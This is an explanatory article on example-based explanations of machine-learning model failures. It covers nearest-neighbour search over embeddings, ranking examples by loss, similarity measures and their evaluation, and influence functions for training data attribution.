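# Example-based explanations of model failures: nearest neighbours and highest-loss examples

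## What are example-based explanations of model failures?

An example-based explanation explains a machine-learning model's behaviour by showing data, such as photographs, patient records or sentences, rather than the numbers inside the model or importance scores for each input feature. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, give a simple example in which a neural network that classifies handwritten digits misreads a 6 as "0". The explanation shows the training images closest to the 6 in the network's internal representation. These images are labelled "0", but a person would read them as sixes. A reader can therefore suspect that mislabelled training images caused the error, without inspecting the network's millions of internal numbers.

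An engineer looking at this error can ask which known cases the image resembles. The answer is a short list of nearest neighbours, the stored examples that a chosen similarity measure ranks closest to the misread 6. The engineer can also ask which cases the model does worst on. To find out, they score every image in a collection by how badly the network did on it and look at the top of the list, which may or may not include the 6. Both procedures let a person form an idea about the model by looking at real examples, but they have little else in common and use different quantities.

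### Predictions, embeddings and loss

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes. Developers build one from training data, which consists of examples with recorded labels. Here the examples are images of digits, and each label records the digit that someone thought the image showed. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit the labels. A large network can fit its training examples almost perfectly, including the odd ones, so high accuracy on them is little evidence of how well it will classify new inputs. Developers therefore measure accuracy on held-out data, which is labelled data they don't use for training. They usually call the part they consult during development the validation set and the part they save for the end the test set.

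For each input, the network computes a probability for every class (ten of them for digits) and normally predicts the class with the highest. It computes these probabilities from the pixels through layers of intermediate numbers. The list of numbers at one of these layers, often the last before the output, is the input's embedding. If two images have almost the same embedding at that last layer, the network will give them almost the same probabilities, however different they look to a person. A neighbour search meant to explain the model therefore usually measures distance between embeddings, because distance between raw pixels depends only on the images.

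Loss is a number for how badly a prediction fits the recorded label. For classifiers the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label, then

loss = −ln *p*

If the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. The loss rises more and more steeply as the probability nears zero, and it has no upper limit, so the highest-loss examples tend to be those where the model gave the recorded label almost no probability. Suppose the network gave the misread image a 0.05 chance of being a 6. Its loss would be 3.0 whether the remaining 0.95 went entirely to "0" or was spread over all nine other digits. For a language model, the recorded label is the next piece of the text, and the same formula applies to each piece. Training aims to lower the average loss over many examples,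 but finding failures requires the loss for each example.

The examples with the highest loss can include correct predictions. In Calvin University's *Classifier Diagnostics*, an exercise on telling cats from dogs, students display the twelve validation images with the highest loss and explain why some of the predictions are correct. With two classes, the model is wrong exactly when it gives the recorded label a probability below half, which means a loss above 0.69. If only five validation images have a loss that high, the other seven images displayed are ones the model classified correctly but with little confidence.

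Strictly speaking, a model failure is a prediction that is wrong about the input, such as an output of "0" for an image of a 6. A computer can detect only that a prediction disagrees with the recorded label, which may itself be mistaken. The difference hardly matters where labels are reliable, but it matters most for the examples with the highest loss.

### Explaining one prediction, auditing a whole model

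*Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023), a survey of methods that explain models with real data, separates local explanations, which concern one decision, from global ones, which concern the model's general behaviour. A list of nearest neighbours is local because it applies only to one image, here the misread 6, and would be different for the next. It also doesn't require the image's label, so a doctor could use it for a patient who hasn't yet been diagnosed.

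Ranking by loss is closer to an audit of a whole collection. It requires recorded correct answers, so it cannot be used for the new patient. It also does not explain the errors it ranks highest. Each entry is a single case, and a person has to notice what several entries share to reach a general statement, such as that the network confuses slanted sixes with zeros. Perhaps this is why Poché and colleagues do not include highest-loss examples among the formats they set out, although people who build models use them all the time.

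The survey covers several other kinds of example. Prototypes are a set of examples chosen to represent a class or a whole dataset, such as a few typical zeros. A counterfactual is the closest example on which the model gives a different prediction. For the misread 6, it might be the nearest training image that the network classifies as a 6. A nearest unlike neighbour is the closest stored case from another class, and some researchers regard this older idea as the ancestor of the counterfactual. A semi-factual is the most distant example that still gets the same prediction. Influential instances are the training examples with the greatest effect on the trained model, so identifying them, unlike the other kinds, involves a claim about cause.

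### Where the two practices come from

People used similar cases to make predictions well before they used them to explain predictions. In 1951 the statisticians Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges developed the nearest-neighbour rule, which classifies a new case by finding the stored cases closest to it and taking the label most of them have. In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved that, as the stored data grow without limit, a rule that copies the label of the single closest case errs at most twice as often as the best possible classifier. A program that works this way can explain each answer by showing the neighbours that determined it.

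Case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program solves a new problem by retrieving and adapting the solutions of old ones, inherited that advantage. Its researchers long assumed that people would find past cases a good explanation, and some later tested this. In *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation*, Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey (2003) built a case-based system for predicting blood-alcohol levels and found that its explanations scored significantly better than rule-based ones. In a clinical test, Doyle and Cunningham, in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System*, found that explanations by precedent made a system for advising on bronchiolitis, a lung infection of small children, more useful to practitioners. That system showed its precedents together with a written justification and an estimate of its own confidence,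 so the result is evidence for the combination more than for the precedents alone.

Nugent and Cunningham (2005) argue in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems* that past cases should persuade users because a case is a fact, whereas a rule is an abstraction that the user may not understand or accept. A case also stays just as easy to read however complicated the model is. They also report that a novice may not see why the retrieved case is relevant, and that the nearest case may not be the best one to show. Other researchers had argued that a case between the query and the decision boundary, the line where the model's answer changes, is more convincing. For example, if a patient with milder symptoms also needed admission, the argument for admitting the current patient is stronger.

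All of this concerns how convincing an explanation is, and convincing people is useful only when the prediction is right. The claim that nobody doubts a past case is also hard to reconcile with the misread 6, where the neighbours are useful because their labels look doubtful.

In *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999) extended case-based explanation from case-based programs to other models. They proposed using a trained neural network or decision tree to measure the distance between cases, and so find the training cases most similar to the one that needs explaining. Their network predicted which pneumonia patients would die. According to Keane and Kenny, the method compared the network's hidden-layer activations (now called an embedding) for the new patient with those for every training patient, and retrieved the training patients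 whose activations were closest. Caruana's group published no detailed results and no trial with users. At about the same time, a South Korean group had a similar idea, but weighted the input features by their importance to the network instead of comparing embeddings.

This step removed the guarantee that the cases shown had determined the prediction. The network predicts from its weights without consulting any stored patient, and a separate search then finds patients who resemble the new one. The display still looks just as it did in a case-based program. Few researchers studied how people respond to such displays. Keane and Kenny went through 1,102 search results for systems that pair a neural network with case-based reasoning to explain the network's predictions, read 90 papers in full, and found 34 that fitted their definition. Fewer than five of the papers they examined adequately tested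 with users whether the cases made a model easier to interpret.

Looking at the worst errors has less academic origins. Developers have presumably always looked at what their models got wrong, but the habit of sorting examples by loss spread largely through teaching. *fastai* (2020) introduces an open-source deep learning library whose simplest layer is meant for beginners and for practitioners who want to apply existing methods. *Interpretation of Predictions*, part of the library's documentation, lists a command called plot_top_losses, which displays a chosen number of the examples with the largest losses. Jeremy Howard taught the technique in the accompanying course, and staff at Weights & Biases, which sells tools for tracking experiments, acknowledge in *Debug Models By Plotting The Top Loss Images* that they learned it from his lectures.

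On 2 October 2020 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote on Twitter that whoever sorts a dataset by descending loss is "guaranteed to find something unexpected, strange and helpful", a remark he has kept on his page *fave tweets wall*. *Clean labels using your model loss*, a tutorial for the open-source text-annotation tool Rubrix, opens with the quotation and mentions fastai's command alongside it. Karpathy does not say that the helpful discovery will be a fault of the model, and the tutorial mainly uses the ranking to find mistakes in the data.

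### Three tempting inferences

Examples are vivid, and a person who looks at a few of them easily concludes more than they support.

One such conclusion is that the similar training examples caused the error. Keane and Kenny draw it in the caption to their misread 6, where they write that the model misclassifies the image because it looks like those training cases. They may well be right, since a cluster of sixes labelled as zeros could easily have that effect. But the search measured only distance, after training. To learn whether those images caused the error, someone would have to correct or remove them, retrain the network, and check whether it still reads the 6 as a "0". The viewer may also misjudge which shared features the model uses. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round, where a person may think the colour matters while the model responds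 to the shape.

A high loss doesn't always mean that the model is at fault. When Rubrix's developers sorted the training examples of AG News, a collection of news items in four classes, by loss, the top item was a report of two bombs near a US military convoy in Baghdad. Its loss was 8.83, so the model had given the recorded label a probability of about 0.00015. That label was sports, but the model had classified the item as world news, which is plainly correct. Ingham and Howard, in a teaching notebook for fastai, also warn that some of their top losses come from images that should not be in the dataset. An example can also have a high loss because it is ambiguous, or because it is atypical, meaning correctly labelled but of a rare kind. If the example is atypical, the model has failed, though perhaps on a kind of input that will rarely come up again.

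A few errors also aren't enough to establish a general weakness. Suppose four of the nine worst images in a display are photographs taken in snow. The model may struggle with snow, but the display can't establish this because it includes only extreme cases and leaves out the snow photographs that the model got right. Four errors in six snow photographs would be a very high error rate, whereas four in five hundred would mean that the model does very well in snow.

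## How are the nearest neighbours of a prediction found?

To find the training images closest to the misread 6, a program needs a pool of stored examples, a network layer to read embeddings from, a measure of similarity, and the number *k* of neighbours to return. It runs every image in the pool through the network once and saves the embedding from the chosen layer. It then runs the query, the image whose prediction needs explaining, through the same network, ranks the stored images by how similar their embeddings are to the query's, and displays the first *k*.

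In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) write this procedure as a short algorithm and add a vote that takes the most common label among the *k* neighbours as a separate prediction. Whoever runs the search must choose the pool, layer, measure and *k* beforehand, and a different choice can produce an entirely different list of neighbours.

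### Choosing the pool, the layer and *k*

The neighbours usually come from the training data, because the network learned from it. But the network has already fitted these examples, so its predictions for them nearly always match their labels and are poor evidence of how well it handles similar images. Held-out neighbours provide better evidence. If the network misclassified six of the ten held-out images closest to the query, its prediction for the query is doubtful, however confident it is. However, the network never learned from held-out images, so a search among them would miss a fault in the training labels, such as the sixes labelled "0".

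The kind of similarity the search finds depends on the layer used. Dong and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image network, and searched the training images separately at each of its 20 convolutional layers. For a photograph of a blue car on a white background, the earliest layers returned images with similar colours and textures but little structure in common. Layers 7, 9 and 14 returned cars with a similar bonnet, headlights and visible tyres. The last few layers returned vehicles in general, some of which looked quite unlike the query.

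The vote's accuracy depended far more on the layer than on *k*. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it matched the network's accuracy at layers 16 and 19 but dropped sharply at layer 15, where the neighbours came from several classes. Two classifiers can be equally accurate yet make mistakes on different images, so good accuracy doesn't show that the neighbours explain the network, although Dong and colleagues take it as a sign that they do. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the vote was more accurate than the network at nearly every layer, so the two must have disagreed on some images, and for those the neighbours support an answer that the network didn't give.

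The last layer before the output is still arguably the best place to search for neighbours when explaining a particular prediction, because the model computes its probabilities directly from that layer. However, the neighbours found there may look so different from the query that a person can't tell what they share.

If only one neighbour is retrieved (*k* = 1), it may be a mislabelled image or a chance match, but a large *k* brings in cases that are only loosely similar. Dong and colleagues use *k* = 10 for CIFAR-10.

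Storage is rarely a problem. ResNet18's last embedding has 512 numbers, so the embeddings of 60,000 images take up about 120 megabytes, and a program can compare the query with all of them. For much larger pools, developers build an index that finds close vectors without checking every one but sometimes misses a true neighbour. Developers have to recompute all the embeddings whenever they retrain the network.

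### Measures of similarity

Let **a** and **b** be two embeddings, and write ‖**a**‖ for the length of **a**, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The common measures are:

Euclidean distance = ‖**a** − **b**‖ = √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²

dot product = ⟨**a**, **b**⟩ = Σ aᵢbᵢ

cosine = ⟨**a**, **b**⟩ / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

A small distance means similar, whereas for the dot product and the cosine a large value does. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show how the measures come apart. Take (1, 0) as the query and three stored examples:

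| Stored example | Distance | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.14 | 0.9 | 0.994 |
| (3, 3) | 3.61 | 3 | 0.707 |
| (5, 0) | 4.00 | 5 | 1 |

The vector (0.9, 0.1) is a better match than (3, 3) by both distance and cosine, as (3, 3) is farther from the query and points 45 degrees away from it. The dot product ranks (3, 3) well ahead because it multiplies the cosine by the lengths of both vectors. The query's length is the same in every comparison, so the ranking depends on the stored vector's length times its cosine. A stored vector of length 100 that is almost at right angles to the query (cosine 0.05) would score 5 and tie with (5, 0). A few very long vectors can therefore rank first for many queries, whatever the queries show.

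Cosine removes this problem by ignoring length, but length can affect the network's output. At the last layer, an embedding five times as long produces class scores five times as large (leaving aside the constant added to each score), which makes the probabilities more extreme. Cosine treats (5, 0) and (1, 0) as a perfect match, although the network may assign a much higher probability to its prediction for one than for the other. Scaling every embedding to length 1 first makes distance and cosine give the same ranking, because the squared distance is then 2 − 2 × cosine.

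Gradient cosine compares how two examples would train the network. For an example *z*, consisting of an input and a label, the gradient **g**(*z*) lists how fast the loss would change as each weight of the network increases. Then

gradient cosine = cos(**g**(*z*), **g**(*z*′))

A high similarity between the gradients of two examples means that training on either one would push the weights in nearly the same direction. The query has no known label, so the program computes its gradient using the class that the model predicted. Gradients have far more entries than embeddings. ResNet18 has 11.7 million weights, so storing full gradients for 60,000 images would take about 2.8 terabytes.

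Another option, used in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026), is to measure the similarity of two inputs by the share of the network's hidden neurons that are in the same state, active or inactive, for both. The reasoning is that inputs with the same pattern of active neurons probably go through much the same computation.

### Three tests of the measures

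Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) ran three tests on fourteen relevance metrics in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*. A relevance metric scores how related a training example is to a query, by similarity or by gradients. They used six datasets of images, text and tables, and models with between 76 and 2.2 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

The model randomisation test ranks the training examples for a query twice, once using the trained model and once using a copy with random weights. If the two rankings agree, the metric depends little on what the model has learned. Distance between raw inputs fails automatically because it gives the same ranking both times. Cosine similarity at the last layer passed, although its rank correlation was still 0.60 on one of the tabular datasets, where zero would be ideal. Cosine similarity over all the hidden layers together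 failed, with a correlation of 0.78 on MNIST, perhaps because even a random network's early layers preserve much of the image.

The identical class test requires the top-ranked training example to have the class that the model predicted for the query. For the identical subclass test, Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged each dataset's classes into two large ones and trained a model to tell these apart. They then checked whether the top example for a correctly classified query came from the same original class. For instance, if a model correctly classifies a cat as an "animal", a frog would be a poor example to justify that prediction. The table gives average success rates for six of the metrics.

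| Relevance metric | Model randomisation | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Cosine, last layer | passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Distance, last layer | passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Distance, raw input | failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Dot product, last layer | failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Influence function | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |

Influence functions, which estimate how the loss on the query would change without a given training example, scored poorly because they have the form of a dot product between gradients. A handful of training images with extremely long gradients ranked at the top for many queries, regardless of class. Dividing out the gradient lengths raised the class score from 0.372 to 0.779. The class score is also an imperfect test of influence functions, because they are meant to measure effect, and a training example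 can affect a prediction without resembling the query.

Hanawa and colleagues recommend gradient cosine. Its near-perfect class score owes a good deal to its formula, however, as their own analysis of logistic regression (a classifier with no hidden layers) makes clear. For that model

gradient cosine = cos(**r**, **r**′) × cos(**x**, **x**′)

where **x** is the input and **r** is the list of predicted probabilities after subtracting 1 from the entry for the label. Suppose there are two classes and the model gives the query a probability of 0.8 of being a cat and 0.2 of being a dog. The predicted label is "cat", so **r** is (−0.2, 0.2). Every training image labelled "cat" has an **r**′ of the form (−*a*, *a*), which makes the first cosine 1. For every image labelled "dog" the signs are reversed and the first cosine is −1. If the inputs are pixel values, which are never negative, the second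 cosine can't be negative either. No dog can then outrank any cat, however closely it resembles the query. With more classes the effect is weaker, but Hanawa and colleagues found that the same term mattered in a deep network too.

Gradient cosine's lead on the class test also came largely from weak models. With a network of 12,000 weights that classified 72% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, gradient cosine scored 0.99 and last-layer cosine scored 0.78. With the largest network tested, which was 89% accurate, gradient cosine scored 0.99 and last-layer cosine scored 1.00.

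### When agreement hides a mistake

The class and subclass tests measure whether an explanation convinces its reader (plausibility), while the randomisation test checks whether it reflects how the model works (faithfulness). Hanawa and colleagues draw this distinction, and they want plausibility because someone who reads "this is a cat because it resembles this dog" may conclude that the model is broken and ignore its predictions even when they are right.

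A measure passes the class test by returning a training example from the predicted class, even when the prediction is wrong. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with logistic regression, the model was only 35% accurate, yet gradient cosine scored 1.00 on the test. So for about 65 images in every 100, the model was wrong and gradient cosine returned a training image from the same wrong class. A measure that always agrees with the model can never warn of an error. Last-layer cosine with the 12,000-weight network returned an image from a class other than the predicted one for 22 queries in 100, though some of those mismatches would be false alarms.

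A display is therefore more useful for finding failures if it doesn't filter the neighbours by class and if it shows each one with its recorded label, the model's prediction for it and its distance from the query. Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, summarise the labels in a single number:

purity = (neighbours labelled with the predicted class) / *k*

They suggest treating low purity together with high confidence as a sign that the model may be overconfident.

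Suppose the network classifies an image as "0" with 95% confidence, but nine of its ten neighbours are labelled "6". If the network also classifies those nine as "0", it is probably wrong about this whole kind of image, unless the labels are wrong. If it correctly classifies them as "6", the query may lie just across the decision boundary, or the chosen measure may not reflect the features the network uses. An even split between "0" and "6" could mean that the image is ambiguous or that labellers disagreed about similar images. Purity doesn't reveal the error in Keane and Kenny's misread 6, because the neighbours' labels all match the prediction and the problem is visible only in the images.

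The neighbours' distance from the query also matters, because the search returns *k* examples even if nothing in the pool is similar. Poché and colleagues warn that where training data are sparse, the retrieved cases may be too far away to be relevant. Each embedding has its own scale, so a developer can interpret a distance by comparing it with the usual distances between held-out examples and their neighbours. If it is larger than nearly all of them, the training data contain few examples like this input. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, an earlier method that Dong and colleagues cite, searches at several layers to estimate how credible a prediction is and to detect inputs unlike the training data.

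*Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) recommends examining the neighbours of wrong predictions on validation data to see whether the features and the distance function suit the task. That advice is for classifiers that base their predictions on neighbours, so a bad neighbour directly causes the error. With a neural network, odd neighbours may come from a poorly chosen distance function for the search, even though the network is working well.

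### Twin systems and feature-guided selection

An embedding can contain information that has almost no effect on the prediction. A twin system, which pairs a neural network with a nearest-neighbour search that explains it, can address this by comparing how much each feature contributes to the prediction. The best-known version is Kenny and Keane's COLE. As Poché and colleagues describe it, COLE computes a contribution score for every feature of the query and of each training example, then finds the training examples whose scores are closest to the query's.

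In the variant COLE-HP, a feature's contribution is its value in the embedding multiplied by the weight that connects it to the class. Suppose the query's embedding is (2, 1) and the weights for the predicted class are 0.1 and 3. The contributions are then 0.2 and 3, so nearly all the evidence comes from the second feature. Suppose two training examples have the embeddings (2, 0.2) and (0, 1). The first is closer to the query in ordinary distance, at 0.8 against 2. However, their contributions are (0.2, 0.6) and (0, 3). The second is much closer when the contributions are compared, at 0.2 against 2.4, because it matches the query on the feature that contributes most to the prediction.

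Caicedo and colleagues use contributions too, but first remove the part of each feature's contribution that other features also account for. On TinyImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes, this raised average purity from 0.654 for ordinary embeddings to 0.713. They call the evidence preliminary. Higher purity means only that the neighbours agree with the model more often, which they may do even when it is wrong.

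Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, abandon closeness to the query in favour of examples typical of the predicted class. They wanted to help people judge digits in Kannada, a South Indian script that the participants in their study could not read. Their method prepares a description of each class in advance:

1. It takes 1,000 training images of the class and uses LIME, a technique that hides patches of an image and watches how the prediction changes, to find the patches that matter most in each.
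2. It merges these patches across images and keeps those that recur or overlap.
3. It blanks out each remaining patch across the class and discards those that have little effect on the model's confidence.
4. It groups the rest into seven clusters by shape, keeps the most important patch from each as a mask, and drops masks that largely duplicate one another.
5. It builds a prototype image of the class from the median value of each pixel.

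To explain a prediction, the method takes training images from the predicted class and scores each of them by

score = ρ Σᵢ ‖**M**ᵢ ⊙ (**N** − **P**)‖²

where **N** is the training image, **P** the class prototype, **M**ᵢ one of the masks, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel, so that only differences inside the mask count. The constant ρ, which Ford and Keane set to 1, has no effect on the order. The user sees the three images with the lowest scores.

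This formula doesn't include the query, which affects the result only through the predicted class, or through a shortlist if an ordinary neighbour search supplies the candidates. If the program ranks the whole class, every query that the model assigns to that class gets the same three images. In Ford and Keane's measurements on 100 test images, the selected images were on average farther from the query than the twin system's neighbours were (6.87 against 4.92), but closer to the prototype (4.14 against 5.55).

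All three images come from the predicted class, so their labels can't reveal a mistake. Users have to detect it from the pictures, by noticing that the query looks nothing like typical members of the class. According to Ford and Keane, this helped non-experts spot errors. But three typical class members give weaker evidence than true neighbours do about what the network responded to in this particular image.

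### Consistency and sufficiency

A neighbour is a poor explanation if the model often gives a different answer to other inputs with the same neighbour. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, turn this idea into two measures. Write *f*(*x*) for the model's prediction on an input *x*, and *e*(*x*) for its explanation, here the single stored example closest to *x*. Let *x*′ be another input drawn at random from the population on which people use the model. Then

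consistency at *x* = probability that *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*), given that *e*(*x*′) = *e*(*x*)

Suppose one stored pneumonia patient is the nearest neighbour of 40 new patients, and the model predicts a high risk of death for 36 of them. The consistency of the explanation is 0.9 for each of those 36 and 0.1 for each of the other four, for whom the stored patient would be a misleading explanation.

sufficiency at *x* = probability that *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*), given that *e*(*x*) applies to *x*′

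An explanation can apply to an input even if the system would have given a different one. If a model classifies a landscape as savannah because it "contains a zebra", then any other picture with a zebra should get the same answer, including one that the system would explain by its baobab tree. When the explanation is a stored patient, it is less obvious whom it applies to. If it applies only to those for whom it is the nearest neighbour, sufficiency is the same as consistency, and nobody can check it without access to the whole pool. Dasgupta and colleagues instead count everyone within a fixed distance of the stored patient. If 100 patients lie within that distance and the model classifies 70 of them as high-risk, the sufficiency for a high-risk patient is 0.7. Averaging sufficiency or consistency over the population gives a score for the whole explanation system.

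Estimating these scores requires explanations that repeat. With ten neighbours from a pool of 60,000, almost every query has a different list, so there is no second case to compare it with. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that if all the explanations are distinct, a finite sample may be unable to distinguish a system that scores a perfect 1 from one that scores 0.5. In one of their experiments, a system explained film reviews by highlighting every word. Its true consistency was 1, but their estimator returned 0 because it gives no credit to explanations that occur only once. An auditor can avoid this problem by showing one neighbour from a small set of stored cases, or by treating similar lists as the same.

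The scores also depend on the population. Dasgupta and colleagues split a census dataset into two groups with different proportions of high earners, and the most consistent explanation method differed between the groups. A hospital therefore can't rely on scores from another hospital with a different mix of patients.

A high score doesn't prove that the search reflects how the model works. If the classes are easy to separate, distance between raw pixels could achieve high consistency but fail Hanawa's randomisation test. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that such conflicts are a general problem, because criteria that compare different things and combine the results differently also rank explanations differently.

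### Does closeness match what the model uses?

Even when a search uses the model's own embeddings, a viewer can be wrong about why two examples are close. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) examines PubMedCLIP, a network that produces embeddings of medical images. The researchers traced the similarity between pairs of chest X-rays from the same class back to individual image features, and found that it rested on annotations on the X-rays instead of signs of disease. A doctor who saw such a pair would naturally assume that the lungs looked alike. The neighbours do reflect what the network responds to, but the doctor couldn't tell from the pictures alone that it was responding to the annotations.

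*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) describes a tool that could help explain why two items are close together or far apart. It hides parts of one item, records how the distance to the other changes, and highlights the parts that bring the two together or push them apart. The tests mainly used images and image-text pairs, and they leave whether people find the highlights useful to later work.

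The nearest neighbours of an unusual input may not visibly resemble it. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) reports on images that look almost empty to people but whose embeddings lie close to a chosen target in OpenCLIP and DINOv3, two general-purpose image networks. The researchers made these images deliberately, and they accept that closeness is often a useful guide to meaning in natural photographs. But when an input is unusual, a near neighbour may not be a real precedent for it, and unusual inputs are where a developer looking for failures is most likely to need one.

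All of these networks produce general-purpose embeddings. If a developer uses one to find neighbours for a separate classifier, the results show which images that network places close together, but the classifier may rely on different features. With the X-rays, the developer could cover the annotations and run both networks again. If the neighbours change but the classifier's prediction stays the same, the annotations affected the search but probably not the diagnosis.

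## Did the similar training examples cause the prediction?

In a *k*-nearest-neighbour classifier, the similar training examples do cause the prediction, because the classifier counts their votes. Deleting one example and recounting shows what it contributed. This test doesn't work for a neural network, whose training images affect predictions only through the weights, because each image changed the same weights as thousands of others. A neighbour search would also return ten images from a pool that the network had never trained on, so an image's place in the list can't show that it had any effect.

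Similarity is still a good reason to suspect that a training image caused the prediction, because training on an image labelled "0" usually makes the network more likely to output "0" for similar images. Whether the image did cause the prediction depends on what the network would have output if it had been trained without that image.

### One hundred copies of the same image

Suppose the training set contains the same image 125 times, with the label "0" on 100 copies and "6" on the other 25. The network's output is the same for every copy, so its average loss on them is lowest when it gives "0" a probability of 0.8, the share of copies with that label. If the query is also this image, all 125 copies have a distance of 0 and a cosine similarity of 1 to it.

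Deleting one of the copies labelled "0" and retraining lowers the probability of "0" to 99/124, or 0.798. Deleting all 100 lowers it to zero. Each copy has almost no effect on its own, although together they account for the whole prediction. The 25 copies labelled "6" match the query just as well but lower the probability of "0". Embedding similarity can't be used to detect this difference because it doesn't depend on labels.

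Exact copies are an extreme case, but the same problem arises in large text collections, which repeat the same facts in many different wordings.

### Retraining without an example

Write *f* for the output of interest, such as the probability of "0" for the query. The effect of a training example *z* is

effect of *z* = *f*(trained on all the data) − *f*(trained on all the data except *z*)

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example affected a prediction. Measuring these effects directly for 60,000 images would take 60,000 more training runs, each leaving out one image. Even that might not be enough, because two runs on the same data give slightly different networks if the initial weights or the order of the examples change. This random variation can easily be larger than the effect of a single example.

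An influence function estimates the effect from one trained model. Statisticians introduced the idea in the 1970s, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017, and Roger Grosse and colleagues scaled it up to large language models in 2023. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss. At that point the gradients of all the examples add up to zero, so their pulls on the weights balance.
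2. Give one example *z* a small extra weight ε in the average. Its pull is now slightly too strong, and the weights start to move.
3. As they move, the gradients of the other examples change and pull back. How strongly they do so depends on the curvature of the average loss, which a matrix **H**, called the Hessian, records. The weights settle after moving by −ε**H**⁻¹**g**(*z*), where **g**(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on *z*.
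4. Multiply this movement by ∇*f*, which lists how fast the output changes as each weight increases.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, write the result, per unit of ε, as

influence of *z* on *f* = −∇*f* · **H**⁻¹**g**(*z*)

A positive influence means more weight on *z* would raise the output. Deleting *z* from a training set of *N* examples corresponds to ε = −1/*N*.

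The formula accurately estimates the effect of deleting one of the 100 copies. If the probability *w* of "0" is the model's only weight, then *f* = *w* and ∇*f* = 1. At *w* = 0.8, the loss on a copy labelled "0" has a gradient of −1/0.8 = −1.25, and the average loss has a curvature of 6.25. The influence is 1.25/6.25 = 0.2, so deleting the copy should change the probability by −0.2/125 = −0.0016. Retraining gives the same figure to four decimal places. But the estimates for all 100 copies add up to a fall of 0.16, while deleting them all lowers the probability by 0.8. The formula describes the effect of a tiny change in the weight given to training examples, and it can be badly wrong about large changes.

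Real networks add further sources of error. For a model with seven billion weights, **H** would have 49 billion billion entries, so researchers approximate it. A common method, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately. Some methods that need less computation leave **H** out, which reduces the formula to a dot product between gradients. The derivation also assumes that training reached a minimum, but developers of large models usually stop before that.

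### Checking the scores against retrained models

An influence score is a prediction about retraining, so a sample of retrained models can test it. The usual test is the linear datamodeling score, which came out of work by Andrew Ilyas, Sung Min Park and colleagues in 2022 and 2023. For one query, it takes four steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Train a new model on each subset and record its output for the query.
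3. Add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset, which gives a predicted output.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and the actual outputs.

If τ(*z*) is the attribution score of example *z*, and *f*(*S*ⱼ) is the output of the model trained on subset *S*ⱼ, then

linear datamodeling score = rank correlation, over all the subsets, of Σ τ(*z*) for *z* in *S*ⱼ with *f*(*S*ⱼ)

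A score of 1 means the attributions put the retrained models in exactly the right order, and 0 means they don't help predict that order. "Linear" refers to the third step, which assumes that the effects of individual examples can be added together.

Attributions can get a perfect linear datamodeling score and still badly underestimate the effect of removing a cluster. Among the 125 copies, each one labelled "0" has an attribution of 0.0016 and each one labelled "6" has an attribution of −0.0064. For a subset of 50 zeros and 10 sixes, the predicted value is 0.016, and the retrained model gives "0" a probability of 0.83. For 45 zeros and 15 sixes, the predicted value is −0.024 and the actual probability is 0.75. Across subsets of 60 images, both numbers rise with every extra zero, so the score is 1. But the same attributions put the effect of deleting all 100 copies labelled "0" at a fifth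 of its true size. Random subsets almost never leave out a whole cluster, so the test can't detect this error. Only retraining without the cluster would reveal it.

### Keyword search against gradients

For language models, researchers disagree about whether gradients find the responsible documents better than a search engine does. The usual comparison is with BM25, a keyword-search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, gives rare words more weight, and doesn't use the language model. In 2021 Pouya Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that simple similarity measures matched influence functions on text classification, and in 2022 Ekin Akyürek and colleagues found that BM25 could outperform gradient methods at tracing facts. In a more recent benchmark by Cathy Jiao and colleagues, BM25 did worse than gradient methods.

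Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that these benchmarks differ in training text, queries and task, so nobody can tell which difference produced the conflict. Tracing real facts has a second weakness, because a document that states a fact counts as a correct answer even though the model may have learned the fact somewhere else.

Yu and colleagues avoided both problems by inventing the facts and varying one property of the training documents at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-weight language model, on two tasks. In one, the documents taught that a made-up function always returns the same made-up answer, and in the other, the documents taught arbitrary sorting rules, such as which queue a stalled vehicle belongs in. The model could have learned these facts only from those documents. The researchers varied the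 number of facts, the number of differently worded documents per fact (from 1 to 50), and whether the training set included distractors, which copied the format of the test question but were about an irrelevant function. For a fact with *N* documents, they measured what share of those documents a method ranked in its top *N*.

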